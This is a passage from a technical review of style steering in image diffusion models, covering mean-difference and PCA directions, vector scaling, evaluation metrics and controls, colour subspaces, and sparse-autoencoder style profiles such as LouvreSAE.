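Averaging over patches removes most of the information about where things are, which helps when the goal is style. But the method then adds the same vector to every patch, so if a painter rendered skies smoothly and foliage roughly, the steered picture gets a compromise between the two.

The alternative is to keep all positions. In the depth-of-field experiment this gave 327,680 numbers per picture, which makes the shortage of images relative to dimensions much worse. The direction can also include layout. If most of the canvases have a horizon at the same height, the mean difference will contain that horizon.

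Treating every patch as its own data point avoids both problems, but the variance would then include differences between sky and ground within each canvas, and PCA would probably return those first.

### Computing the direction

The PixArt researchers compute a separate direction for each layer and step. They stack the 35 averaged activations with the concept and the 35 without it, subtract the overall mean and take the first principal component. This is pooled PCA with equal sets, so in the simple model it finds the concept only if the squared length of the shift exceeds four times the largest content variance. Some layers may not meet this condition, so one layer's component might represent watercolour while another's represents the difference between people and landscapes.

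The concept still became steadily stronger in the pictures as the researchers raised the steering strength, and the results looked much like those of the mean difference. Prompt pairs make the task easier than paintings would, since the 35 scenes come from templates and every positive prompt states the concept explicitly. Both sets also use the same scenes, so content doesn't bias the mean difference.

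Adding the first two components looked better than using the first alone. The researchers take this as a hint that some concepts occupy a small subspace rather than a single direction. A simpler explanation may be that style and content are entangled, so the first component blends the two and the second contains some of the style that the first missed. Together the components can span a plane that contains the style exactly, as they would in the earlier example of two equally strong directions 45 degrees apart. In that case, the ideal combination of the two components is the mean difference. Comparing the combined vector with the mean difference would help distinguish these explanations.

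Gaintseva and colleagues avoid the question by averaging. They generate pictures from pairs of prompts such as "A picture of a man, baroque style" and "A picture of a man", average the cross-attention outputs for each side over patches and pairs, and subtract one average from the other. Under the theory, this is the preferred estimator when the prompts are matched.

The mean difference can still do badly. Wang and colleagues compared it with their learned direction on ImageNet photographs of the kuvasz, a large white dog. The mean difference produced a recognisable kuvasz in 6.2 per cent of pictures, many of them showing a similar dog standing in profile. The learned direction did so in 30.5 per cent, with more varied poses. This looks like content leakage, in which the mean difference captures the most common pose as well as the breed.

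They also derive the best direction for telling two groups apart when both have the same bell-shaped spread. If δ is the mean difference, Σ the covariance within each group and σ the noise-to-signal ratio, the direction is proportional to

(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ δ

where I is the identity matrix. Along a direction with content variance ν, the formula divides the mean difference by ν + σ². Suppose the difference contains equal amounts of brushwork and garden, with variances of 1 and 9, and σ is 1. The brushwork is divided by 2 and the garden by 10, so five times as much brushwork remains. PCA has the opposite preference. The difficulty is that Σ has to be estimated, and forty canvases are far too few for that. For the kuvasz, Wang's team used 1,300 pictures of the dog and 8,900 others.

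### Fixing the sign and the length

The PixArt researchers set each component's sign using the mean difference, as described earlier, and Wang and colleagues use an equivalent rule based on the pictures' labels. Wang's team sets the signs before combining several directions because two of them could otherwise partly cancel.

Next, the PixArt researchers scale each component to the length of the mean difference in its layer, so a layer where the concept barely changes the activations gets only a small shift. But this assumes that the component points towards the concept. If its cosine with the mean difference is only 0.3, the scaled vector produces 30 per cent of the intended shift, plus a perpendicular shift about 95 per cent as long as the intended one.

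Finally, they divide the vectors for all layers by one common number, the length of the vector formed by joining them all together. If two layers had mean differences of lengths 3 and 4, that number would be 5, and the resulting vectors would have lengths 0.6 and 0.8. At the default strength of 2.0, the pushes at the two layers would be 1.2 and 1.6. A single setting now controls every layer, but a strength of 1 no longer reproduces the average style shift. In this example, that would take a strength of 5.

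### Adding the vector during generation

PixArt-α uses classifier-free guidance, and the researchers steer only the run with the prompt. If u is the prediction without the prompt, c the prediction with it and w the guidance scale, the final prediction is

u + w(c − u)

A change of Δ in c alone therefore changes the result by wΔ. Their guidance scale, w, was 4.5, so guidance multiplied the effect of steering by that amount. A steering strength that works at one guidance scale may thus be far too weak or too strong at another. If steering had changed both predictions by Δ, the result would have changed by only Δ.

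Some implementations, including that of Konovalova's team, shrink the steered activation back to its original length, and *Attribute Vector Steering in Stable Diffusion* recommends doing so. Rescaling stops a large strength from producing activations of sizes the network wasn't trained on, but it doesn't protect the content, because when the total length is fixed, a larger steering vector leaves less room for everything else. Wang and colleagues instead scale the steering vector to the size of the activation. On CIFAR-10, they added a vector as long as the activation itself.

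Adding a concept worked more reliably in the PixArt experiments than subtracting one, and combinations such as concept A minus concept B were much less stable. The researchers suspect that the prompt keeps putting back what steering removes. A fixed subtraction also has no natural stopping point, because it pushes a patch that never contained the concept just as hard as one that did. CASteer avoids this by measuring how much of the concept each patch contains:

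h' = h − β max(0, v·h) v

Here v has length one, and β sets the overall strength. With β = 1, a patch loses exactly the part of its activation that points along v, and a patch with none of the concept is unchanged. In pictures made with SDXL, the product v·h for a Snoopy vector was high on the patches that showed Snoopy and low everywhere else, including in pictures of Pikachu and an ordinary dog. A rule of this kind is probably a good choice for weakening a style.

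### Measuring style and content

A steered picture should gain the style and keep its subject, so a test needs at least two scores. Both commonly come from CLIP. For example, *Sissi* (2026), which generates pictures in the style of a reference image, measures style by the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of the result and the reference. It measures content by the cosine between the embeddings of the result and the prompt. With a set of paintings, the average of their embeddings can replace the embedding of the single reference.

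That average includes content as well as whatever all pictures have in common. For example, suppose an embedding has three numbers, for style, subject and the common part, and the style average is (2, 0, 10). A neutral picture at (0, 3, 10) has a cosine of 0.94 with it. Correct steering moves the picture to (2, 3, 10) and raises the score to 0.96. Steering that adds no style and only replaces the subject with the average one moves the picture to (0, 0, 10), a worse result that scores higher, at 0.98. Subtracting the neutral average first and measuring only the distance moved along the mean difference ranks the three pictures correctly, with scores of 0, 2 and 0.

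CLIP similarity has a further problem when the steering vector itself comes from CLIP space. Adding the mean difference to an embedding moves it towards the style average by construction. A generator such as Kandinsky then draws a picture to match that embedding, and the test encodes the picture with CLIP again, so a high score mostly confirms that the generator followed its input. A vector from the denoising network doesn't have this advantage, so CLIP similarity isn't a fair way to compare the two. Scoring with a different encoder removes the most direct part of the advantage.

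VGG style loss, also called Gram loss, is older and independent of CLIP. VGG is a network trained to classify photographs. At a chosen layer it produces many feature maps, each of which records how strongly some pattern appears at every position. The Gram matrix has one entry for every pair of maps:

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

where F_ik is the value of map i at position k. The loss is the squared difference between the Gram matrices of two pictures. The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where. Uncentred SVD starts from the same kind of matrix, with pictures in place of positions. The loss responds to texture and colour and is largely blind to composition, so it would miss a painter's habit of elongating figures.

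*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced a more specialised measure, the contrastive style descriptor (CSD). Its training pulls two pictures' vectors together if they share any style label and pushes them apart if they don't. It also treats two copies of one picture as a match when they have been altered only in ways that preserve style. According to *MegaStyle* (2026), the labels (artists, media and movements) are so coarse that pictures under one label can look very different. CSD began as CLIP's image encoder, so it may still share some of CLIP's biases.

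*StyleJudge* (Lokesh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared several such scores with human ratings of 728 pairs of source and stylised pictures in ten styles. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Gram loss reached 0.041 and CLIP similarity 0.168. LPIPS, which measures how much two pictures differ perceptually, reached −0.404 when staying close to the source counted as good, so raters tended to prefer the pictures that had changed more. Even the best automatic judge in the study, a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters, reached only 0.327. The human ratings are noisy, since each pair had only one rater, from the project team, and two raters' scores in a small pilot correlated at only 0.25.

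Human judgement also has limits. For *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026), Deng, Ioannou and colleagues collected 34,608 votes from 264 people on 864 stylised pictures. Participants compared two pictures at a time and answered separate questions about style and content. When both pictures came from the same source and style reference, agreement between annotators was 0.663 for content and 0.547 for style, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on style fell to 0.389 when the references differed. People are evidently more reliable when they compare two versions of the same scene, so steered pictures should share a prompt and a seed.

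Content scores are easy to misread too. In the spectacles experiment by Prakash and colleagues, the decoder blocks worked best for Jack Sparrow, but the CLIP score for matching the prompt fell from 0.32 to 0.25 with those blocks and stayed at about 0.33 with the others. The prompt didn't mention spectacles, so the score may partly have penalised the intended change. A strong style can lower a content score in the same way, even when a viewer would recognise the subject at once.

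### Controls for a fair test

Any sufficiently large push distorts a picture, and a distorted photograph can look a little like a painting. Steering with a random direction of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from the size of the push rather than its direction. *Steering Awareness* (2025), which concerns language models, includes such a control, scaled to the length of the mean difference. The random vector should be added at the same layers and steps as the real one, and several draws are better than one. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.1 between a component and the mean difference is well above chance, although far too small for steering.

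The mean difference should be a second baseline, computed from the same pictures and scaled to the same length as the PCA direction. It is simpler than PCA, so PCA is worth using only if it produces better pictures.

The test prompts should name subjects that don't appear in the style set. If the painter specialised in gardens and harbours, kitchens and astronauts make good tests. Any greenery in a steered kitchen must come from the vector or the model's defaults, and comparing it with the unsteered picture shows which. In the PixArt experiments, a vector for surprise made only from prompts about people also worked on a cat. The style score should also use only paintings that weren't used to compute the vector.

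A test should use several steering strengths, because almost any method can look good or bad at a single one. Konovalova and colleagues did this when removing glasses, hats and smiles from portraits. As they tripled the strength, the share of pictures that still showed the feature fell from 79.5 to 49.1 per cent, while perceptual change in the rest of the picture, measured by LPIPS, rose from 0.273 to 0.535. Plotting style gained against content lost gives a curve for each method, and methods can be compared fairly at the same loss of content. Each point on a curve needs several seeds, because results can vary widely between them. In the same team's Snoopy tests, which used 80 prompts and nine seeds, the standard deviation of the average score across seeds was 0.24 before steering and 1.52 after.

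## What the leading components capture

The leading components depend on the pictures chosen for PCA. Pictures of everything a generator can draw differ mainly in subject and layout, while plain coloured squares differ only in colour. Most published results come from generated pictures or from sets that vary in one controlled attribute, but they still allow a fairly confident prediction about the works of a single painter.

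### Broad samples of generated pictures

Before diffusion models became common, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used principal components to steer generative adversarial networks (GANs) in *GANSpace*. GANs turn a random vector into a picture in one pass. In StyleGAN, a popular GAN, a small network first converts the random vector into another vector, w, which feeds every layer of the generator. The researchers computed w for a million random vectors and applied PCA to the results, which took about two minutes on a desktop computer. They edited a picture by adding a multiple of a component to its w. BigGAN, another GAN, has no w, so they applied PCA to the activations of an early layer and used linear regression to find the matching change in the random vector.

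In every model the researchers examined, only the first 20 components made large changes to viewpoint and layout. Later components changed appearance, background and detail without changing the layout. In a StyleGAN2 model that draws cats, they fixed the first eight of the 512 PCA coordinates and randomised the rest. The pose and camera angle stayed roughly constant while the cat's appearance and the background changed. When they randomised the first eight and fixed the rest, the pose changed and the colours stayed the same. When they repeated the test with eight random directions, randomising those eight changed almost nothing, while randomising the rest changed almost everything.

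Colour and texture tend to appear in later components than layout, so the first component is unlikely to capture style. This pattern is not limited to photographs, since one of the models was trained on paintings from WikiArt, an online art collection.

However, the order of the components depends on the training pictures. The face model was trained on carefully aligned portraits, and none of its components moved the face sideways or up and down. In models trained on aligned pictures, the first few components often changed appearance as well as geometry. Training on pictures with similar layouts should therefore make appearance changes show up in earlier components, although a painter's works rarely offer much choice of layout.

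Many components also mixed attributes. The second component for faces combined head rotation with gender, and applying it only to the generator's first three layers rotated the head with less change in gender. Making a car look sportier also put it on an open road, and making it look more like a family car put it in woods or on city streets, probably because marketing photographs show cars in those settings.

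Diffusion models have no single vector like w. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck across all denoising steps, which earlier researchers had named h-space. The paper's model generates celebrity faces without a prompt. Its bottleneck has 512 numbers at each position of an 8 by 8 grid, or 32,768 per step.

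They generated a sample of faces, saved these activations at every position, and applied PCA separately at each step. They then joined the first components from all the steps into one editing direction, the second components into another, and so on. This works only if components of the same rank have the same meaning and sign at every step.

Several of the resulting directions changed pose, smile, gender or age. Haas and colleagues compared the two leading directions with random directions of equal length. The leading directions clearly changed the image, for example by turning the head, while the random ones barely altered the face. Lengthening the random directions damaged the picture without adding anything recognisable.

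This is probably because generated faces vary a lot along a leading component, so a step along it usually leads to another plausible face. The variance along a random direction averages only 1/32,768 of the total. The comparison shows that the components are meaningful in the model, but any direction along which pictures naturally vary would probably pass the same test, whether it represented style or subject.

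Haas and colleagues found that nearly all the directions changed the whole face. A smile was the only local change they saw. In models trained on images of churches and bedrooms, the first five components changed the pictures in ways that were harder to interpret, which they attribute to less structured training data. Most folders of paintings are closer in structure to the church and bedroom images than to aligned faces.

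The bottleneck may also be a poor place to look for brushwork. When the researchers swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces, gender and other high-level features transferred but the backgrounds did not. Fine marks might not transfer either, since the U-Net's skip connections carry detail around the bottleneck.

For attributes they could name, Haas and colleagues used the mean difference instead. In one experiment, they took real photographs of 100 people, each with a neutral face and several expressions, and ran the sampler backwards from each photograph to recover its h-space activations. Adding the mean difference in activations between an expression and the neutral faces gave generated faces that expression. The evidence is a set of example pictures, but it shows that collected photographs can supply a direction when they come in matched pairs.

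They also tested a way to remove unwanted attributes from a direction. If v₁ is the wanted direction and v₂ the unwanted one, the corrected direction is

v₁ − (v₁·v₂ / |v₂|²) v₂

which is at right angles to v₂. Using CLIP to score the edited faces, they found that a direction for glasses changed the glasses score by 0.32 but the age score by 0.68. After the correction, the changes were 0.38 for glasses and 0.13 for age. However, the effect on the score for wearing a hat rose from 0.14 to 0.36, so directions at right angles in h-space can still have overlapping effects on the picture.

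### Samples from one prompt

A prompt specifies only part of an image, and the rest varies randomly from one sample to the next. PCA on many images from the same prompt should therefore find the variation that the prompt left unspecified. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to list the variations a diffusion model can produce for a concept such as "monster" or "toy".

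Their method has three stages:

1. Generate about 5,000 pictures from one prompt with different random seeds. At each denoising step, estimate the finished picture from the current noise prediction.
2. Encode these estimates with CLIP and apply PCA to the embeddings.
3. Train one small adapter, called a slider, for each component.

The adapters are needed because the generator has no input for a CLIP image embedding. Each adapter is a low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a layer's weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A. For component v, training minimises

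1 − cos(Δφ, v)

where Δφ is the CLIP embedding of the picture with the slider minus the embedding without it. The loss is zero when the slider moves the embedding exactly along v, however far it moves. A user can then scale the slider up or down and combine it with others.

For a fixed amount of training, rank-one adapters worked best. In these, B is a single column and A a single row, so for an input x the adapter adds (A·x)B to the layer's output. B therefore works much like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. But B comes from training and isn't a principal component of the layer's activations, so SliderSpace shows what PCA finds in CLIP space but gives little evidence about adding a component directly to an inner layer.

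The main experiments used a version of SDXL that needs only four denoising steps. Finding 64 directions took less than two hours on one data-centre graphics processor. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to name the sliders from pairs of pictures, but its labels were not always right. For example, it called one slider for "scientist" a "Black Lab Technician", although the pictures didn't show whether the person was a technician or a scientist. Like the GAN and h-space components, these directions need someone to interpret them.

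For artistic styles, Gandikota and colleagues used the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist" and kept 64 components. The prompt does not specify which style, so style is one of the things that vary, unlike in a style set.

SliderSpace tested its sliders against a list of 4,388 artists that SDXL can imitate, which volunteers had compiled by hand. It generated two pictures of buildings in a landscape and two of characters for each artist, or 17,552 in all. It then generated the same number of pictures using three randomly chosen sliders at a time, and used FID to measure how closely the two collections matched. The slider pictures matched the artist pictures more closely than those made with a generic prompt about a famous artist, a list of 4,388 style names written by language models, or 64 Concept Sliders, an earlier kind of adapter that needs a named attribute for each slider.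 Ten SliderSpace directions were enough to equal the 64 Concept Sliders, and the score improved up to about 40 directions.

People also compared the results in 1,000 pairs of nine-picture grids. The table gives the share of comparisons that SliderSpace won.

| SliderSpace compared with | More diverse | More useful |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with real artists' names | 54% | 63% |
| Prompts with style names from language models | 73% | 67% |
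| Generic prompts | 87% | 88% |

PCA can therefore find a wide range of styles when the sample contains them. However, these tests measured the variety of whole collections, not whether one slider changed a picture's style without changing its subject. The researchers add that a slider may not correspond to any particular artist.

The choice of representation also affects the result. When Gandikota and colleagues looked for directions in the model's estimates of the finished picture, instead of in the CLIP embeddings of those estimates, the sliders controlled colour, texture and shape. They considered this a failure because they wanted the sliders to control meaning. Someone trying to reproduce a painter's colours and textures might prefer these sliders, but wouldn't want the shapes to change. DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, performed about as well as CLIP overall, and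 FaceNet, a face recognition encoder, gave finer control over faces.

Components from a broader sample can still help restore variety. Models trained to use fewer steps tend to produce similar pictures for a given prompt. Gandikota and colleagues found 64 general sliders from 8,000 varied captions and switched some on at random. Across 30,000 captions, this lowered the four-step model's FID from 15.52 to 12.12, close to the original SDXL's 11.72. The sliders evidently capture real differences between pictures, but this test of variety doesn't show how well they control a picture.

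### Sets that vary only in colour

Colour is PCA's clearest success because researchers can make images that differ only in colour. In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) encoded 400 solid-colour images with Flux.1's autoencoder. They averaged each latent over its patches, centred the 400 averages, and applied PCA. The first three components accounted for 100 per cent of the variance.

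The first component runs from dark to light. The second and third form a plane in which the hues lie around a circle, with grey at the centre and more saturated colours farther out. Together, the three components resemble the hue, saturation and lightness (HSL) model of colour.

The result shows that the encoder places plain colours in a flat three-dimensional space. Plain colours vary in only three ways, but this did not guarantee three components, because the encoder is nonlinear and could have bent the colours into a curved shape that needed many more dimensions. Pach and colleagues found the same arrangement in the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image.

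Adding one of these components is not enough to set a colour, because every patch starts near mid-grey and moves outwards to its final colour during generation. The researchers measured this movement on 26 generated pictures of coloured walls and calculated an average position and a spread for each of the 50 denoising steps. They use these figures to convert a half-finished latent to the scale of a finished one. To translate between positions in the three-dimensional space and HSL colours, they interpolate between eight reference points: six hues, black and white.

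They then combine two ways of changing the colour. One adds the same offset to every patch:

c′ = c + (c* − c̄)

Here c is the patch's position in the colour space, c* is the target colour, and c̄ is the average over the patches. The steering vector depends on the picture's current colour. This method works early but can destroy texture if applied too late. The alternative is to convert each patch to HSL, shift its hue, saturation and lightness, and convert it back. This preserves the differences between patches but has little effect early, when the patches are still close to grey. Pach and colleagues blend the two methods and usually apply the change once, at step 9.

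On GenEval, a benchmark that includes prompts for objects in particular colours, only 9 per cent of pictures had the right colour when it was removed from the prompt. Setting the colour through the latent raised this to 72 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when the prompt named the colour. In a finer test with 20 kinds of object and 51 colours, changing only the object's patches left an average hue error of 14 degrees, compared with 30 degrees for naming the colour in the prompt. The method also changed the rest of the picture less than changing the prompt did. On the GenEval prompts, the perceptual difference from the original in greyscale (LPIPS) was 0.35, compared with 0.49 for a changed prompt.

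PCA worked here because only the wanted property varied. In a folder of works by one painter, by contrast, the subject varies while the style stays the same. An equivalent set for style would show the same scene in many styles, so that the subject cancelled out. Even then, PCA would return the main differences between those styles, and finding one particular style would still require labels or the mean difference.

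Solid colours cannot show whether the colour directions also affect shapes. In *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025) tested this with a second set of pictures. First, they encoded 300 uniformly coloured images with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, whose latent has four numbers, or channels, at each position. Three components held over 99 per cent of the variance. As in Flux.1, one followed intensity and the other two formed a hue circle, though finding three dimensions out of four is a weaker result than finding three out of Flux.1's larger number.

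They then encoded 80 greyscale pictures of simple shapes, kept only some of the four channels, and decoded the results. They scored the recovered structure from 0 per cent (every channel set to zero) to 100 per cent (all four intact). Channel 1, which is mainly about intensity, recovered 72 per cent by itself. Channel 3, which carries most of the green–magenta axis, recovered almost nothing, but channel 4, which carries most of the blue–orange axis, recovered 56 per cent. A step along the blue–orange direction can therefore interfere with shape, which an analysis of flat colours could not have revealed.

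*On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) extends this finding to photographs and more models. The researchers studied the autoencoders of five generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four channels to FLUX.2 with 32. They encoded ordinary pictures, added a constant to one channel at every position, and decoded the result. Small constants changed only the colour, but larger ones also altered edges and textures, which lowered a measure of structural similarity that ignores colour and brightness.

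Single channels usually affected a mixture of colours, so the researchers used SVD to find cleaner directions. They changed each channel by several amounts in pictures of seven reference objects and measured how far the object's colour moved along the lightness, green–red and blue–yellow axes. They then applied SVD to a table of these responses and got three combinations of channels, one for brightness and two for opposing pairs of colours.

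The usual procedure ranks directions by how much the pictures in a collection vary along them. This table instead records effects on the finished picture, so a direction ranks highly when it changes colour strongly. The same approach might work for style, with a style score in place of the colour measurements, but that score would have to separate style from content reliably.

Santamaria and colleagues used the directions to produce exact colours given as numerical codes. Their method checks the object's colour partway through generation, and a small trained network predicts how far to move along each direction. On one of two colour systems in the GenColorBench benchmark, the method raised Flux.1's accuracy from 5.9 to 81.2 per cent, compared with 52.0 for the best earlier method. On the other system it reached 43.2 per cent, slightly below the earlier method's 48.0. Large shifts sometimes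 distorted the object, which is consistent with the earlier experiment.

The same directions can transfer a palette from a reference picture to a new one. Palette is part of most painters' styles, so this copies part of a style with comparatively little risk of changing the subject. It does not transfer brushwork or drawing, and the evidence for it consists of examples.

All three colour studies examine the latent that enters and leaves the denoising network, so they don't show whether three components would also capture colour in its inner layers.

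### Paintings in a style classifier

The best-known PCA study of actual paintings used networks that classify styles but cannot generate images. In *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine* (2018), Elgammal, Mazzone and colleagues trained several image classifiers on 76,921 WikiArt paintings to distinguish 20 styles, from Early Renaissance to Pop Art. The most accurate classifiers chose the right style about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers then applied PCA to the classifiers' activations for 1,485 paintings by 60 artists.

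In the study's final networks, six to ten components accounted for 95 per cent of the variance, and the first two accounted for 60 to 74 per cent. Elgammal and colleagues took this as evidence that a small number of factors underlie the history of Western style. But they had added two layers to these networks, of 1,024 and 512 units, to force a more compact representation. The table compares the networks before and after this addition. "Pre-trained" networks had first learned to recognise objects in photographs.

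| Network | Components for 95% of variance, before | After | Share of first two, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, pre-trained | 201 | 9 | 60% |
| AlexNet, paintings only | 397 | 10 | 63% |
| VGGNet, pre-trained | 55 | 7 | 67% |
| VGGNet, paintings only | 36 | 7 | 73% |
| ResNet, pre-trained | 491 | 6 | 74% |

The classification task also helps keep the number of components small. A classifier with 20 possible answers needs at most 19 independent directions to separate them, because only the differences between the answers' scores matter. The low count probably reflects the networks and their task as much as it reflects art history.

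The networks' leading components correlated with when the paintings were made, even though the networks never received the dates. In the pre-trained AlexNet with the extra layers, the first two components had correlations of 0.46 and 0.55 with the year of creation. Plotted against each other, they arranged the paintings roughly in a circle, from the Renaissance through Baroque and Impressionism to abstract art.

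The same components also correlated with qualities described by the art historian Heinrich Wölfflin, who compared styles using five pairs of opposed visual qualities. Another art historian rated 1,000 of the paintings on each pair. In all the networks, the first component correlated most with planar versus recessional composition, or whether a painting arranges things parallel to its surface or leads the eye into depth. These correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.53 in absolute value. The second component correlated most with linear versus painterly form, or clear outlines versus blended patches of paint, at 0.26 to 0.48.

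Even a correlation of 0.53 means the rating accounts for only about 28 per cent of the variation along a component. Elgammal and colleagues also interpret the first component as a contrast between figurative art and abstract or distorted art. That is partly a difference in subject matter, so the component may combine subject matter with style. In every network, one of the first five components had almost no linear correlation with any of Wölfflin's pairs.

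The choice of paintings again affected the order of the components. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 62,000 WikiArt paintings, which include far more twentieth-century art, time no longer correlated best with the first two components. In VGGNet, time correlated most strongly with the fifth component.

Individual styles didn't match single components closely either. In VGGNet's first three components, styles such as Cubism and Impressionism formed spikes pointing away from a central cloud. Principal components must be at right angles to each other, and the spikes were not, so the components could not all follow them. The researchers also tried independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions that need not be at right angles in the original space. Several of its seven directions each matched one style, including Baroque and Cubism. ICA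 may be a better first choice than PCA for a collection that mixes several styles.

These results are correlations and don't test steering. A classifier outputs a label rather than an image, so adding one of these components to it can't show whether a picture becomes more painterly. A component can correlate with a quality without being able to produce it in a generator.

The training labels also helped. The networks were trained to predict style, which favored keeping differences in style and did little to preserve differences in subject that didn't help with that prediction. An image generator has to keep both because it must draw the subject as well.

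### The works of one artist

Elgammal's team had a collection with many styles and a network trained to tell them apart. PCA on one painter's works in an ordinary image generator has neither that range of styles nor a network trained to distinguish them. Centring removes whatever the works share, so the leading components should mostly describe differences among the painter's works, such as portraits versus landscapes or dark scenes versus bright ones.

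Some of those differences may be stylistic. Van Gogh's early Dutch pictures are dark and brown, and his later French ones are much brighter. PCA on both periods could return a direction from one to the other, which would be useful for choosing between them. That direction would not distinguish Van Gogh from other painters, and using it to make a picture more like the late work would make it less like the early work.

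SliderSpace provides the most direct evidence of what the leading components capture. Gandikota and colleagues found directions for the concept "Van Gogh art" using CLIP embeddings of generated pictures. They report that this concept varied less in CLIP space than a common one such as "person". With the seed fixed, they applied different combinations of the sliders to the prompt "Image of a dog in the style of Van Gogh" and obtained a range of pictures.

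This fits the prediction that the components describe variety within Van Gogh's style, but the support is weak. The researchers give examples without measurements and don't describe what each slider changed. The prompt also named Van Gogh, so it could have supplied the style by itself. Applying the sliders to a plain "image of a dog" would be a more informative test. If the components contain only differences between Van Gogh pictures, the image should change without becoming reliably more like a Van Gogh. Repeating the test with his real paintings and with activations from inside the generator would also help.

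If the prediction is right, the components could still help clean up a style vector. In the earlier example, a painter's mild preference for the countryside turned the mean difference from (2, 0, 0) into (2, 1, 0). The first principal component of the style set was the subject axis, (0, 1, 0). Removing that component from the mean difference with the projection that Haas and colleagues used gives (2, 0, 0), the true style. In a real model, the projection would also remove any part of the style that overlaps with the main content direction. It would be sensible to remove only components that pass the split-half test and to check the pictures at each stage.

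## Style vectors built from sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also turn a set of paintings into a steering vector. PCA derives its directions from the set alone, and with only forty paintings, those directions mostly capture how the paintings differ from one another. An SAE has already learned thousands of directions from other pictures, so the paintings are needed only to identify which of those directions they share.

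LouvreSAE, which Panda and colleagues released in December 2025, builds style vectors from sparse autoencoder features. It defines style as what stays constant while subjects vary, so it counts a feature as part of an artist's style if the feature is active in most of the artist's pictures.

### From paintings to a vector

Panda and colleagues first trained an SAE on the CLIP embeddings of about 5.15 million images, a set with a strong emphasis on art. Each embedding has 1,280 numbers, and the dictionary has 16 times as many features, or 20,480. Training keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, leaving an average of about 32 active features per image.

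The trained SAE then works for any artist. Panda and colleagues had 40 training images and 10 test images for each one. They build and use a style vector as follows:

1. Embed each training image with CLIP and encode the embedding with the SAE. The result is a list of 20,480 strengths, nearly all of them zero.
2. Keep a feature if it is active in at least a share P of the images. They set P to 0.6, which means 24 images out of 40.
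3. Average each kept feature's strength over the images where it is active, and multiply by a constant S, which they set to 5. Every other feature gets zero. They call this list a style profile.
4. Multiply each kept feature's direction by its number in the profile and add up the results. This gives an ordinary steering vector, Δ, with 1,280 numbers.
5. Embed a content image, add αΔ to its embedding with α at 2, and pass the sum to Kandinsky 2.2, which draws the new picture.

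S and α multiply the same quantity, so only their product matters. At the standard settings, each kept feature is added to the content image's embedding at ten times its average strength. Panda and colleagues also tried setting features to fixed values instead of adding to them, but this was less stable.

They chose CLIP embeddings because the encoder can process a real painting directly.

The method has no neutral set for comparison, so a feature that is active in almost every picture passes the threshold as easily as one specific to the artist.

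### An example with four paintings

Suppose a painter's style set has four pictures and the dictionary has five features. The table gives the strength of each feature in each picture.

| | Thick brushwork | Muted colours | Greenery | Boats | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Garden | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Portrait | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Fruit and leaves | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
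| Share of pictures | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average where active | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Profile (P = 0.6, S = 5) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only brushwork and muted colours reach the threshold. Faces and boats have the largest strengths in the table, but each appears in only one picture, so both are excluded. Centred PCA on the same numbers would do nearly the opposite, because its first component would mainly separate the portrait from the harbour and the garden.

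Suppose embeddings have three numbers, the brushwork direction is (1, 0, 0) and the muted-colour direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Decoding the profile then gives the steering vector 10 × (1, 0, 0) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (16, 8, 0). If α is 2, the embedding of a dog photograph moves from (5, 3, 20) to (37, 19, 20). The third number, which might represent the dog, stays the same.

The threshold is sharp. If the harbour picture also had some trees, with a greenery strength of 3, greenery would be active in three of the four pictures and would enter the profile at 15, above the brushwork. If 23 of a painter's 40 canvases showed gardens, the profile would leave out greenery, but with 25 it would include greenery at full strength.

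### Choosing and labelling the dictionary

Panda and colleagues compared 18 versions of the SAE and chose one that combined accurate reconstruction of embeddings with a high stable rank, although another version was more accurate. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values of the matrix of feature directions, divided by the largest squared value. It is close to 1 if a single direction dominates the dictionary. Doubling the chosen version's learning rate would have raised the variance explained only from 73.4 to 73.5 per cent but cut the stable rank from 675 to 158, and many features would have pointed in similar directions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *D-Scope* that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary.

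Dictionary size involved a similar trade-off. Dictionaries with fewer than 10,000 features gave broad concepts, while those with more than 80,000 captured fine textures but contained more near-duplicates. About a fifth of the features in the chosen dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active.

To label each feature, the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that reads images and text, the 12 pictures in which the feature was strongest. They also showed it a picture of a plain white sphere steered along the feature's direction, which helps to separate a texture from the objects that usually have it. They checked and corrected the labels for the thousand features with the highest average strength. These labels include watercolour, chiaroscuro, cross-stitch and flat design.

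A labelled profile lets the user see what the vector contains before steering with it. The profiles for Cézanne and Renoir, for example, share many features, but thick brushwork is stronger in Cézanne's. If a profile includes greenery, the user can set that feature to zero, whereas a principal component has no labels to guide such an edit. It would still be hard to decide whether some features belong in a profile. LouvreSAE has a feature for reflections in water, which could be part of a painter's style or could appear only because the painter often painted rivers.

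### An earlier dictionary for CLIP

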